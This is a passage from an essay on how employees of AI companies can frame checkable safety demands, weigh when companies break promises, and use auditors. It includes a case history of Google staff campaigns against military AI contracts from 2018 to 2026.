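A demand that the company "take safety seriously" fails every one of these tests, and managers can sincerely reply that they already do. Staff can improve it by asking what they would see if the company met it. For example, if safety researchers wait weeks for chips that product teams get the same day, the researchers could ask for 5 per cent of the company's compute to go to safety research.

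The staff in the example also need to say what the 5 per cent is a share of. OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 per cent, but only of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. One commenter on Shlegeris's post thought that 3 per cent of a lab's whole compute would probably be more. The staff might specify all the compute that the company uses for research and training each quarter, excluding what it uses to serve customers. They should count the chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that safety researchers actually use, because otherwise the company could offer chips only when the researchers have nothing ready to run. The rule should excuse the company if the researchers simply leave their chips idle.

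They also have to settle what counts as safety research, or the company could reach 5 per cent by counting its work on making the chatbot more polite. The head of the safety team and a senior manager could agree a list of projects that qualify at the start of each quarter.

To check how compute was used, both sides can rely on the log kept by the software that assigns jobs to chips. A named safety researcher reads the log itself, not a summary, and a deputy can take over if that person leaves. The agreement lets whoever reads the log tell the other signatories the percentage. Without that permission, they would have to keep quiet or break the rules if the company treats compute figures as confidential, as Anthropic does.

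The last part of the ask is that if the share falls short, the company makes up the difference in the following quarter and starts no new large training run until it has. No manager would believe forty people who threatened instead to resign over three-quarters of a percentage point.

Suppose the company uses 200 million chip-hours for research and training between January and March. Safety research should get 5 per cent, or 10 million. The log shows it got 8.5 million, so the company owes it 1.5 million in the spring on top of the normal 5 per cent. Staff and managers will get the same figure from the log even if they disagree about whether the company takes safety seriously.

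The ask's weakness is that it measures the resources given to safety research, not the results. The company could hand over the chips and ignore the findings, or let the team shrink until nobody is left to use the chips. If 0.3 per cent is enough for useful work, as the critic from Google thought, a shortage of chips may not be the obstacle. Staff who know that the problem is an executive who overrules bad test results should write an ask about test results.

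### What the public can check

People without access have to rely on what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much they can learn this way. Sixteen companies had signed the eight commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The researchers turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gets outsiders to attack its models in search of weaknesses. They gave a company a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and didn't use leaks or news reports.

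The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple got 13. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero there, and the average given in the paper's abstract is 17 per cent. The results section gives 22.9, but the average can't be above 21 because none of the other five companies met all three indicators. The next weakest category was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34 per cent and half the companies scored zero.

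A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that publishing too much about security can weaken it. A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise.

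One indicator asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The researchers looked for a named team and a document showing it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. A safety team member at any of the other fourteen companies could probably have answered the question in a minute. Vague wording also caused trouble. The two people who scored each company disagreed at first on almost a quarter of the 480 judgements, even though every answer was yes or no. Staff who think the meaning of their ask is obvious might show it to two colleagues before sending it.

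Later scorecards have similar limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives Anthropic the best overall grade, partly for its transparency, and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks what companies disclose, the public still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

Staff can still use these scorecards. A commitment that the company has signed but scored zero on makes a convenient ask, because managers can hardly object to the principle. If they reply that the safeguard exists but nobody has written about it, publishing a page about it takes little work, and outsiders can then keep monitoring it after the staff who asked have left.

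### What insiders miss

An employee sees only part of the company. In a comment under *Ten people on the inside*, one reader feared that a company would stop teams from sharing information, so that a safety group couldn't inspect risky work without an ally in every department. The critic from Google thought that no one would need to do this on purpose, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He guessed that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree. The former OpenAI employee who regretted his part in policies for show had wanted better security at the company, but said that if this had been his reason for leaving, he would first have tried harder to find out what security it had.

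The problem could get worse if a company handed most of its research to AI systems and kept its main project among a small trusted group, a scenario also imagined by the commenter who feared blocked information. Other employees would keep their jobs but know little more than a newspaper reader.

Confidentiality rules may prevent an employee who sees a broken promise from saying so. OpenAI had assigned Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers it fired that autumn, to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, though in public it has cited the handling of sensitive information. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining employees can't tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and that some of them may soon have to decide whether to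 raise their own concerns.

Money can also bias the employees who would check a promise. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but many of these employees do, and they stand to lose money if they discover that a profitable model is unsafe. Even honest employees might read an ambiguous test result a little more favorably, or put off asking for the log until after the share sale.

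Loyalty and familiarity with the company's problems can have a similar effect. Shlegeris says that taking the companies' point of view made his suggestions more practical, but he worries that it also led him to think too much about what people with weak influence can do and too little about how to bring about major changes. He has this worry even though he doesn't work at one of the companies. Someone who has spent three years at one may have stopped thinking of the larger asks at all.

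### When an outside auditor does better

All this suggests that staff should sometimes use their leverage to bring in an outside auditor. The table compares what the public, an employee and an auditor with good access can usually find out.

| What someone wants to know | The public | An employee | An auditor with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has published a policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
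| Whether the safety team can delay a launch | Rarely | Usually, if on or near the team | Through documents and interviews |
| How much compute safety research gets | No | Only with access to the record | If the agreement covers it |
| What design a new model will have | No | Only on certain teams | Often not |
| Whether other companies do the same | In part | Hardly at all | If it works with several companies |

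An auditor is most useful when the evidence is spread across departments that no signatory has access to, or when the finding has to convince people outside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave the assessors their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. No employee of any one company could have seen all of this. Auditors are also the better choice when the only employees able to read the evidence have a large financial stake in the answer.

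They have weaknesses of their own, which METR acknowledged. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently partway through. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it objected to redactions sparingly and left out some unflattering claims that it considered poorly supported and not very relevant. METR stands by its findings, but an employee with savings and other job offers may be freer to risk displeasing the company than an auditor who hopes to work with it again.

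Staff are also better placed than outside auditors to check a promise that the company must keep every week. METR's assessment covered one month, with another planned for late 2026. A company that cut the safety team's compute in April could restore it before the auditors returned, but the safety team would notice the cut within days.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, but model architecture remains off limits. Balesni and his colleagues were worried about a change of architecture, and the staff who build the model may be the only people who can check anything about it.

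If staff ask for an auditor, the request should state the date, what the auditor may see and publish, and who chooses the auditor. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own auditors, which worries some experts. The request should also define "employee-level access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026, but judged that they gave less access than Sam Altman had pledged.

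Staff should also ask for written permission to talk to the auditor in private. METR has interviewed key Anthropic employees for one review of the company's risk reporting. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. It has since proposed that developers allow private staff interviews as a rule. An employee could then tell the auditor which log to open, and the auditor could report its contents without putting the employee's job at risk.

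## Bargaining with a company that does not mean its promises

An employee who knows which logs to check can find out that the company has broken a promise, but usually not why. If safety researchers got 2 per cent of the chips instead of the promised 5, the managers may have planned badly, panicked when a rival released a better model, or never intended to keep the promise. Pressure that works in one case can be useless in another.

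### Three kinds of company

Staff have little need to threaten a company that means its promises and can afford the safeguard. They mostly help by telling it what it doesn't know, for example that its monitor misses half of what the models do, or that a better one would cost less than the finance department believes. They can also help a willing executive win an argument with colleagues, who may care more about losing a research team than about the monitor. A written promise is still worth having, because the next chief executive may be less willing.

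The leaders of a company under competitive pressure want the safeguard too, but fear that rivals will overtake them if they adopt it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI, argues that this pressure tends to erode voluntary commitments. The newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a stronger argument from Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who thought in 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. If so, leaders' concern for safety can make little difference to how they act.

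Staff can help a company under competitive pressure by getting its rivals to accept the same burden. *Unions for AI safety*, a forum post, notes that unions often negotiate with several companies at once, even in fiercely competitive industries. If staff at three developers get their companies to adopt the same test, none loses ground to the others. Staff can also turn to governments, as more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies did in July 2026, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

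Company leaders can also use fear of rivals as an excuse. Staff can test whether this is happening by asking for something that would not slow the company down, such as a public list of every change to its safety rules. If the leaders refuse that too, competition is probably not their only reason.

The leaders of an insincere company agree to a safeguard only because staff might otherwise leave. The safeguard will last about as long as the pressure does, so staff have to notice when the company breaks its word and penalize it for doing so.

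A company's sincerity can vary between its leaders and over time. The chief executive may mean a promise that the head of product sees as a way to keep the researchers quiet, and a sincere company can come under pressure to break its promises as soon as a competitor catches up.

### When breaking a promise pays

The earlier model compared the cost of a concession with the loss from refusing it. A company that has already conceded faces a similar choice about whether to keep its word. Let d be the chance that staff find out about a breach, and q the chance that they then act. L is still the loss they would impose, and C is what the company saves by breaking the promise. Breaking it pays when

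C > d × q × L

In the earlier example of the forty researchers, where all the numbers are invented, losing them would cost the company $200 million and the safeguard costs $30 million. If d is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the expected penalty is also $30 million, so the company has nothing to gain or lose by breaking its promise. If the staff get access to the log and d rises to 0.8, the expected penalty rises to $80 million, even though q and the cost of losing the researchers stay the same.

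Repeated checks have a similar effect. If each quarterly check independently has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the four checks in a year will expose it.

The formula also implies that an insincere company may agree more readily than a sincere one. Suppose the staff ask for a safeguard that costs $100 million, and there is a 25 per cent chance that all forty will leave if the company refuses. Refusing would cost the company $50 million on average. A sincere company would refuse, because keeping its word would cost twice as much, but an insincere one would agree, because it expects to break the promise and pay an average penalty of only $30 million. A quick yes to a very expensive request may therefore be a sign that the company does not intend to keep its promise.

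### The ways out

A company unwilling to keep a promise rarely has to break it openly, because it can usually change one of the quantities in the formula instead. The cheapest method is to set up a safeguard without the resources it needs. For example, the company announces a safety team and appoints a head, but gives the team no chips. C falls almost to zero, even though outsiders can see that the team exists.

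The company can also redefine what counts as safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) observes that people often count research as safety work by default if a safety team released it. A company could therefore assign its safety team to improve the product and still report that it had kept its promise. Managers who do this may even believe they have kept it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) finds no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, and gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began as a safety technique.

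A promise can be worded so narrowly that it never binds the company that makes it. Wang and colleagues record that the first White House commitments, in July 2023, covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. A company slightly behind the leader could have released one model after another without the commitments applying to any of them. The wording that eight more companies signed that September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

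A company can also weaken a promise by rewording it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August said only that it "may notify" them.

If a promise covers only one team, the company can give the work to another. Suppose managers promise the group in the opening example that it won't have to start a training run without a monitor. They could still have people in a different office, who never asked for a monitor, start the run without one. Staff should therefore ask for a promise that names the model or the kind of run and applies to everyone in the company.

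The company can also revise the rule itself, and then there is no breach for staff to discover. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced each commitment in the public safety frameworks of twelve developers from one version to the next, and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. Companies had published an account for 392 important changes. The account didn't mention the change at all in 30 per cent of these cases. In another 34 per cent, it named only the general kind of commitment affected, or left out the direction or substance of the change.

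Companies' accounts of their changes were also less clear about weakened promises than about strengthened ones. Readers could not properly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled rate of progress from a threshold for AI-driven research, but its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu makes no claim about intent, since the people who write these accounts may simply be proud of what they have added.

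The study reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half if 173 new commitments are included. Language models did much of the coding, and no human apart from the author coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed mostly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the combined 64 per cent.

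Other ways of getting out of a promise make staff less likely to act on what they know. Delay is the hardest to judge, because sincere companies also miss deadlines. After six months, some of the people who won the promise will have left, and the rest may not want to reopen an argument they thought was over. Retention bonuses help the company here too, especially if they are paid in shares that vest over several years.

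The company can lower both d and q by isolating or dismissing the organisers. It can reassign the person who reads the log, or move to another building the colleague everyone else was waiting for. It may have a legitimate reason for either decision.

Finally, the company can wait until it needs the staff less, perhaps because AI does more of their work. If losing all forty would cost only $60 million, the penalty for breaking the promise would fall to $9 million. Even if better checking then raised d to 0.8, the penalty would be only $24 million, still less than the safeguard costs.

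### What a concession shows about the company

Staff would like to know whether their company means its promises before it breaks one. Asking the leaders doesn't help, because an insincere company has every reason to sound sincere. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, gives the standard solution, which is to look for a costly signal, an action that requires so much sacrifice that only someone who really cares would take it.

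A concession shows sincerity only if it is worth making for a company that means to keep its promise and too expensive for one that doesn't. A high price alone isn't enough, because an insincere company may spend a lot if it expects to gain even more. The table compares three concessions, using invented figures and assuming that a company gains $40 million if its staff believe it.

| Concession | Net cost to a sincere company | Net cost to an insincere company | What agreeing shows |
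|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | $1 million | $1 million | Almost nothing |
| Funded safety team | $5 million | $5 million | Little |
| Outside auditor with power to publish | $10 million | $130 million | That the company probably means it |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without loss. A public statement can be one if it names an act and a date, because the company then risks embarrassment if it does not follow through. Most public statements are vaguer. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a critical post, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of mentioning many possible risks and benefits to please opposing audiences while committing themselves to nothing specific. Whatever the companies' motives, an insincere company risks nothing by making a statement that no event could prove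 false.

A safety team might cost a company $50 million a year. But a good reputation for safety probably makes it easier to attract talented staff and customers, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out. If that benefit is worth $45 million a year, the net cost is only $5 million, and an insincere company would pay it for the same commercial reasons as a sincere one. The team may do excellent work, but its budget is weak evidence of what the company's leaders will do when the team finds something inconvenient.

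An auditor costs a company more if it plans to break its promises, because the auditor might expose it. Suppose hosting the auditor costs $10 million, the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding a broken promise, and publishing the finding would cost the company $150 million in lost staff and customers. A company that plans to break its promise then faces an expected cost of $130 million.

If a company can block publication of an auditor's findings, its agreement to be audited is almost no evidence that it means its promises, because an insincere company then risks little more than a sincere one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an exit clause that would give a company this power, so that the public learned only the purpose and dates of the review. A company may also invite auditors only when it expects a good result, so it shouldn't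 choose the dates alone.

A refusal is harder to interpret, because a sincere company may worry about its trade secrets. Staff could propose that the auditor use company laptops and take no copies away. If the leaders accept those terms but insist on the right to suppress the report, trade secrets were probably not their main worry.

Even the best signal shows only what the leaders intend now. A company that welcomes an auditor in March may still abandon its promise in September because a rival has moved ahead.

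### What staff can still do

Staff who doubt their employer should prefer measures that are hard to reverse. Suppose the $30 million safeguard takes $25 million to build and $5 million to run for a year. If the company has only promised to spend the money next year, it can save the full $30 million by breaking its promise. Once the safeguard is built, switching it off saves only $5 million, so even the $9 million penalty from the weakened team would be enough to protect it.

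They should also ask early, before their leverage shrinks. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that promises that depend on executives' goodwill will not last long once a company answers to public shareholders. The post recommends writing safety into the terms on which businesses buy AI, so that removing a safeguard would cost the company sales. A customer's lawyer can then object to a breach even if every researcher who asked for the safeguard has left.

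Like that contract, an auditor can provide a check that management does not control. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would decide what the reports say, and the company could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. Serious findings that management leaves unresolved would go to the board or another oversight body. Staff could add a term requiring the company to announce publicly if it ends the arrangement early.

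Staff could instead ask the company to publish something it already writes, which takes less work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests basing public reports on the confidential quarterly reports that California requires on catastrophic risks from companies' own use of AI. Staff could also ask for a redline, a copy of the safety framework with every change marked. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five important changes, while the company's descriptions left two of them unclear or unmentioned. If the company publishes the redline 60 days before the changes take effect, staff have time to object.

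Checks also depend on people being able to talk safely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with treaties between states, suggests that inspectors interview every employee for the same length of time, so that a longer meeting doesn't give away a whistleblower. An auditor could interview a company's safety team the same way, though some of the interviews would yield little.

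When the company breaks a promise, staff should treat the breach as evidence of whether it is sincere. Suppose they think the company is 60 per cent likely to be sincere. They also think a sincere company would miss a deadline one time in five, and an insincere one four times in five. After one missed deadline, the chance that the company is sincere falls to 27 per cent. After a second, it falls to about 9 per cent, if the two misses had unrelated causes.

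Leaders who report a shortfall themselves and make it up the next quarter look more sincere than leaders who say, after someone else finds it, that the promise was only a goal. Staff who conclude that the company is insincere should stop accepting promises and ask for things it can deliver before the training run starts.

### The case that staff make the pretence work

The opposing view is that safety-minded staff help an insincere company by working there. *It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, a half-joking forum post, gives a simple model of this. In the model, a company gains credibility with the public and governments once it employs enough researchers who are known to worry about AI. Each researcher asks only whether joining would make the company slightly safer. The company offers each of them a tiny safety improvement, and they all accept because it is better than nothing.

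In an invented example, forty such researchers give the company credibility worth $50 million. If the company spends an extra $10,000 on safety for each one who joins, it gets that credibility for $400,000. Bargaining together, they could have asked it to spend up to $50 million on safety. One commenter objected that companies have to bid against each other for these people, which should raise the price. That seems right, but the company may pay the higher price in salary instead of safeguards.

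The post offers no data, and its author calls it a joke that captures something true. The argument is strongest when q is close to zero. Staff who would never act on a breach do not deter one, even if they can see a lot, and their names still help the company recruit. Staff who read the logs and would act on a breach make it riskier for the company to break promises, and this might matter more than the credibility they give it. Outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart, and staff can't easily tell which group they are in until the company tests them.

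Staff can at least be careful about when they publicly endorse a company. Praising its safety practices in public, as the anonymous employee advised new recruits to do, rewards a sincere company, but it also rewards an insincere one before it has kept its promises. A recruit could wait until the new safety team has received its first quarter's allocation of chips.

### What the case histories should show

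If this account is right, the record of staff pressure at AI companies should show several patterns.

- Companies should keep promises that staff can easily check, such as declining a particular contract, more often than promises about resources, such as a share of compute.
- Concessions that staff win during a crisis or a hiring race should weaken once the company needs those staff less, unless the company has already built or signed something that is hard to undo.
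- Companies that blame competition for dropping a promise should drop it when rivals are close behind. If a company with a comfortable lead drops the same promise, fear of rivals is a poor explanation.
- Companies should usually soften or reinterpret a safety rule before they openly break it, and staff should protest less about a change in wording than about a visible event.
- After staff show that they can act together, an unwilling company should spend more on keeping individuals or removing organisers than on the safeguard they asked for.

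## Google: staff and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google is a good test of these predictions because its staff won a large concession in 2018 and enough time has passed to see what became of it. The dispute was over military use of AI, not over people losing control of it. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned over military work in October 2026, thought that attention to "rogue" models lets leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. But the methods the staff used, including letters, resignations and a union drive, would work equally well in bargaining for a safeguard.

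### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google had a contract to work on it. In 2018 staff campaigned for the company to pull out. Andrias recounts that they circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that thousands signed the letter and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and its work on the project ended in 2019.

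Andrias says the campaign worked, and the order of events supports her, but there are other possible explanations. A company of Google's size could easily do without a single project like Maven, and letting a contract run out is less awkward than cancelling it. Some leaders may also have had their own doubts. Lovely notes that in the same year, DeepMind and its three founders headed the signatories to an open letter saying that no machine should decide to take a human life.

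Google later won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, which is hard to square with the explanation that it had a general distaste for military work. The other explanations mostly suggest why the staff didn't need to push very hard. In the earlier model's terms, C was low. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had always meant pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. This is easiest when the project is worth little to the company.

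The concession ended Google's involvement in Maven, but the project continued. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and the US military has reportedly used the system to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Employees who wanted no part in the project got what they asked for, but the concession didn't keep AI out of drone warfare, as some may have hoped.

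### The promise on weapons

After the protests, Google published its AI Principles, which included a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The promise seemed a bigger win than the lapse of one contract because it also covered future contracts, though a company can sell an army cloud storage and an AI assistant without building a weapon. The Next Web lists changes at Google since 2018, including winning its share of the cloud contract and supplying its Gemini model to 3 million Pentagon personnel.

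Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, shows how little the promise helped staff to check what customers were doing. HR NEWS cites an email in which a Google lawyer warned before the bid that Google would have to accept non-negotiable terms and would have "almost no ability to sue" over permitted uses. In 2024 Time magazine reported on a draft contract for consulting work for Israel's defence ministry but found no evidence that the military was using Google Cloud for targeting, though an employee who suspected this would have had trouble finding out.

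In April 2024 staff held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google kept the contract and fired about 28 people that week. The protesters' group puts the eventual number fired at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its buildings, but some of those fired said many of them had not gone inside.

In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance after more than six years. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, announced the new policy with another executive. Time magazine asked him whether he had compromised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence. According to Lovely, he denied it and attributed the change to geopolitical uncertainty, saying that nobody could now take it for granted that democratic values would win.

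Hassabis may well have believed this. He had given up a lot of money to get Google's original promise on military work, so he is a poor example of a leader who never meant the later one. Staff still lost that later promise. His reason is also hard to test against the record, because it concerned rivalry between states. The earlier prediction about companies that blame competition applies only when a rival company is close behind, and a fear for democracy doesn't depend on that.

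Hundreds of DeepMind workers have signed petitions about how militaries use their technology, and their concern has grown since the 2025 rule change, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report based on The Guardian's coverage. But they did not ask Google to recognise a union until 2026, when the company was already doing what the change allowed. This fits the prediction that companies will rewrite a rule before they act against it, and that staff will react more to the act than to the rewriting.

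### The letter and the classified contract

By April 2026 Google was negotiating to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees sent a letter to Sundar Pichai. The signatories worked at DeepMind, in the cloud division and elsewhere, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP (2026). Earlier in the year, nearly 1,000 Google employees had joined OpenAI staff in a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

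The April letter asked Google to refuse all classified work, including work that the signatories might have considered harmless. They explained that harmful uses might otherwise "occur without our knowledge" (Quartz, 2026). This demand was sensible because staff could check whether Google had met it. They could find out whether Google had signed a contract, but most of them can't see what happens on a classified network, so a promise to allow only acceptable uses would have been nearly worthless to them. The drawback was that Google would have had to give up a whole class of business.

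The signatories wrote that their closeness to the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses (SiliconANGLE, *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026). But they cited a news site on the negotiations, and seem to have known little more about the deal than that site's readers did. They were also nearly too late, as Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, was already defending the agreement on the Tuesday (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026).

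The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful" purpose. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, it reportedly rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions. Google can therefore point to limits that sound much like what staff wanted, but the Pentagon in effect decides what counts as appropriate oversight and control. Google has since said that it reviews its public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and its AI Principles, which no longer contain the promise on weapons.

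The letter contained no threat of a penalty, and Google made no concessions. The day after Google announced the contract, Liguori stopped work by taking sick leave and holiday, which she called a personal sick-out. She was one engineer on a power-grid project, so her absence could not delay Gemini.

### The DeepMind union

In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as the representatives of at least 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office. The CWU said that 98 per cent of its members there had backed the request in a vote. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". This objection has some merit, because the vote covered only people who had already joined the union and is weak evidence of how other staff would vote.

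The workers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google had granted versions of two of these before, in the 2018 principles and in the ethics board that DeepMind's founders won in 2014. The right to refuse would be new. It is probably the easiest of the four to grant, since Google could reassign an employee who occasionally refused a project without losing the customer. Employees would also know immediately if managers ignored it. But if a whole team refused the same project, the effect would be like a strike, so Google may hesitate to grant the right.

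The campaign also threatened research strikes against products such as Gemini. Computer Weekly reported only that DeepMind staff around the world were "considering" them. None seems to have taken place by late October, when Liguori, who had helped organise the campaign, said, "We should have gone on strike this year." A manager who had waited six months for the strikes would reasonably have lowered their estimate of p.

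Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks had a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If they failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, for compulsory recognition, according to Reuters (2026). The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that the same unions had already sought compulsory recognition at Google's UK company, but Google still had no recognised union in the UK in May 2026. The company told DeepMind staff by email that the talks could lead to a vote of all eligible employees, and that joining a union would not affect how it treated them.

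On 1 December 2026 the unions were still unrecognised, but a ballot was approaching. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 people will be able to vote and that the union will win if more vote yes than no. The organisers hope more than half will take part. The account comes mainly from union supporters, so it may make their prospects look better than they are.

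In a separate agreement in November, Google let another union, Prospect, into its UK offices to recruit among more than 7,000 staff (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect can now talk to employees there, but Google hasn't recognised it, so it can't yet bargain for them. The deal excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, and Google said it signed to comply with a new law.

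Even a win in the DeepMind ballot might not get the unions a discussion of military contracts. When Google refused voluntary recognition, a spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind now argues that staff may negotiate only over such things, and not over which contracts they work on. The compulsory procedure does cover only those three subjects, so Google could accept the result and still decline to talk about the Pentagon. But the union would have a lasting organisation and a list of members, which would make it easier to call a strike.

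Staff won one concession that autumn, over their freedom to criticise the company. Some DeepMind contracts in the UK barred researchers from disparaging Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, says he raised this in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. He then quit over military work. On 21 October he published the clause, and Liguori told the BBC about hers the same day.

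Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. By 3 November the company had removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, so current employees had only the executive's assurance, although Steinhorn reported in December that Google was considering amending those too. Two public resignations had achieved more than an internal complaint, but this was a small concession for Google, and the military contracts that the two had resigned over did not change.

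### Why 2018 worked and 2026 did not

| Episode | Ask | Leverage | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave the project | Thousands of signatures, several resignations | Google let the contract lapse | Google left in 2019 and Palantir took over |
| AI Principles, 2018 | Limits on later military work | The same campaign | A promise on weapons and surveillance | Until February 2025 |
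| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract | Sit-ins at two offices | Google fired between 28 and about 50 people | No concession |
| Classified work, April 2026 | Refuse all of it | A letter from more than 600 staff | Google signed the agreement | No concession |
| DeepMind union, from May 2026 | Recognition and limits on military use | Scarce skills, possible research strikes | Talks, with a ballot to follow | Undecided on 1 December 2026 |
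| Lifetime ban on criticism, autumn 2026 | Remove it | Two public resignations | New terms for new hires, a promise not to enforce the old ones | Too recent to say |

Current and former Google staff told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 workers since 2025. In bargaining terms, workers' outside option has got worse. Dan Freedman, an engineer who has spent 14 years at Google, told Bansal that workers no longer have several other jobs to choose from.

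This probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. In July 2026 more than 4,500 US Google workers signed a petition for better protection against layoffs, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can See Your Greedy Side'*. That was about seven times as many as signed the April letter, so plenty of staff were still willing to sign a demand addressed to Pichai. DeepMind researchers are also still scarce, and Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years and worries about people leaving. The labour market therefore explains the caution of ordinary Google engineers better than it explains that of DeepMind researchers.

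Google had also made protest harder to organise. One person told Fortune (2026) that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This matters a great deal on Granovetter's account of thresholds, because people who are waiting for others to join first need to see them. The 2024 dismissals presumably raised some employees' thresholds. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin is now suing Google, saying it unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes his claims.

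The staff may have been less united. Liguori told The Intercept that her colleagues broadly supported limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but that military use in general was "a much more debated topic". Many accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. A letter against all classified work therefore went further than some sympathetic colleagues wanted, although its demand was easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons would have been.

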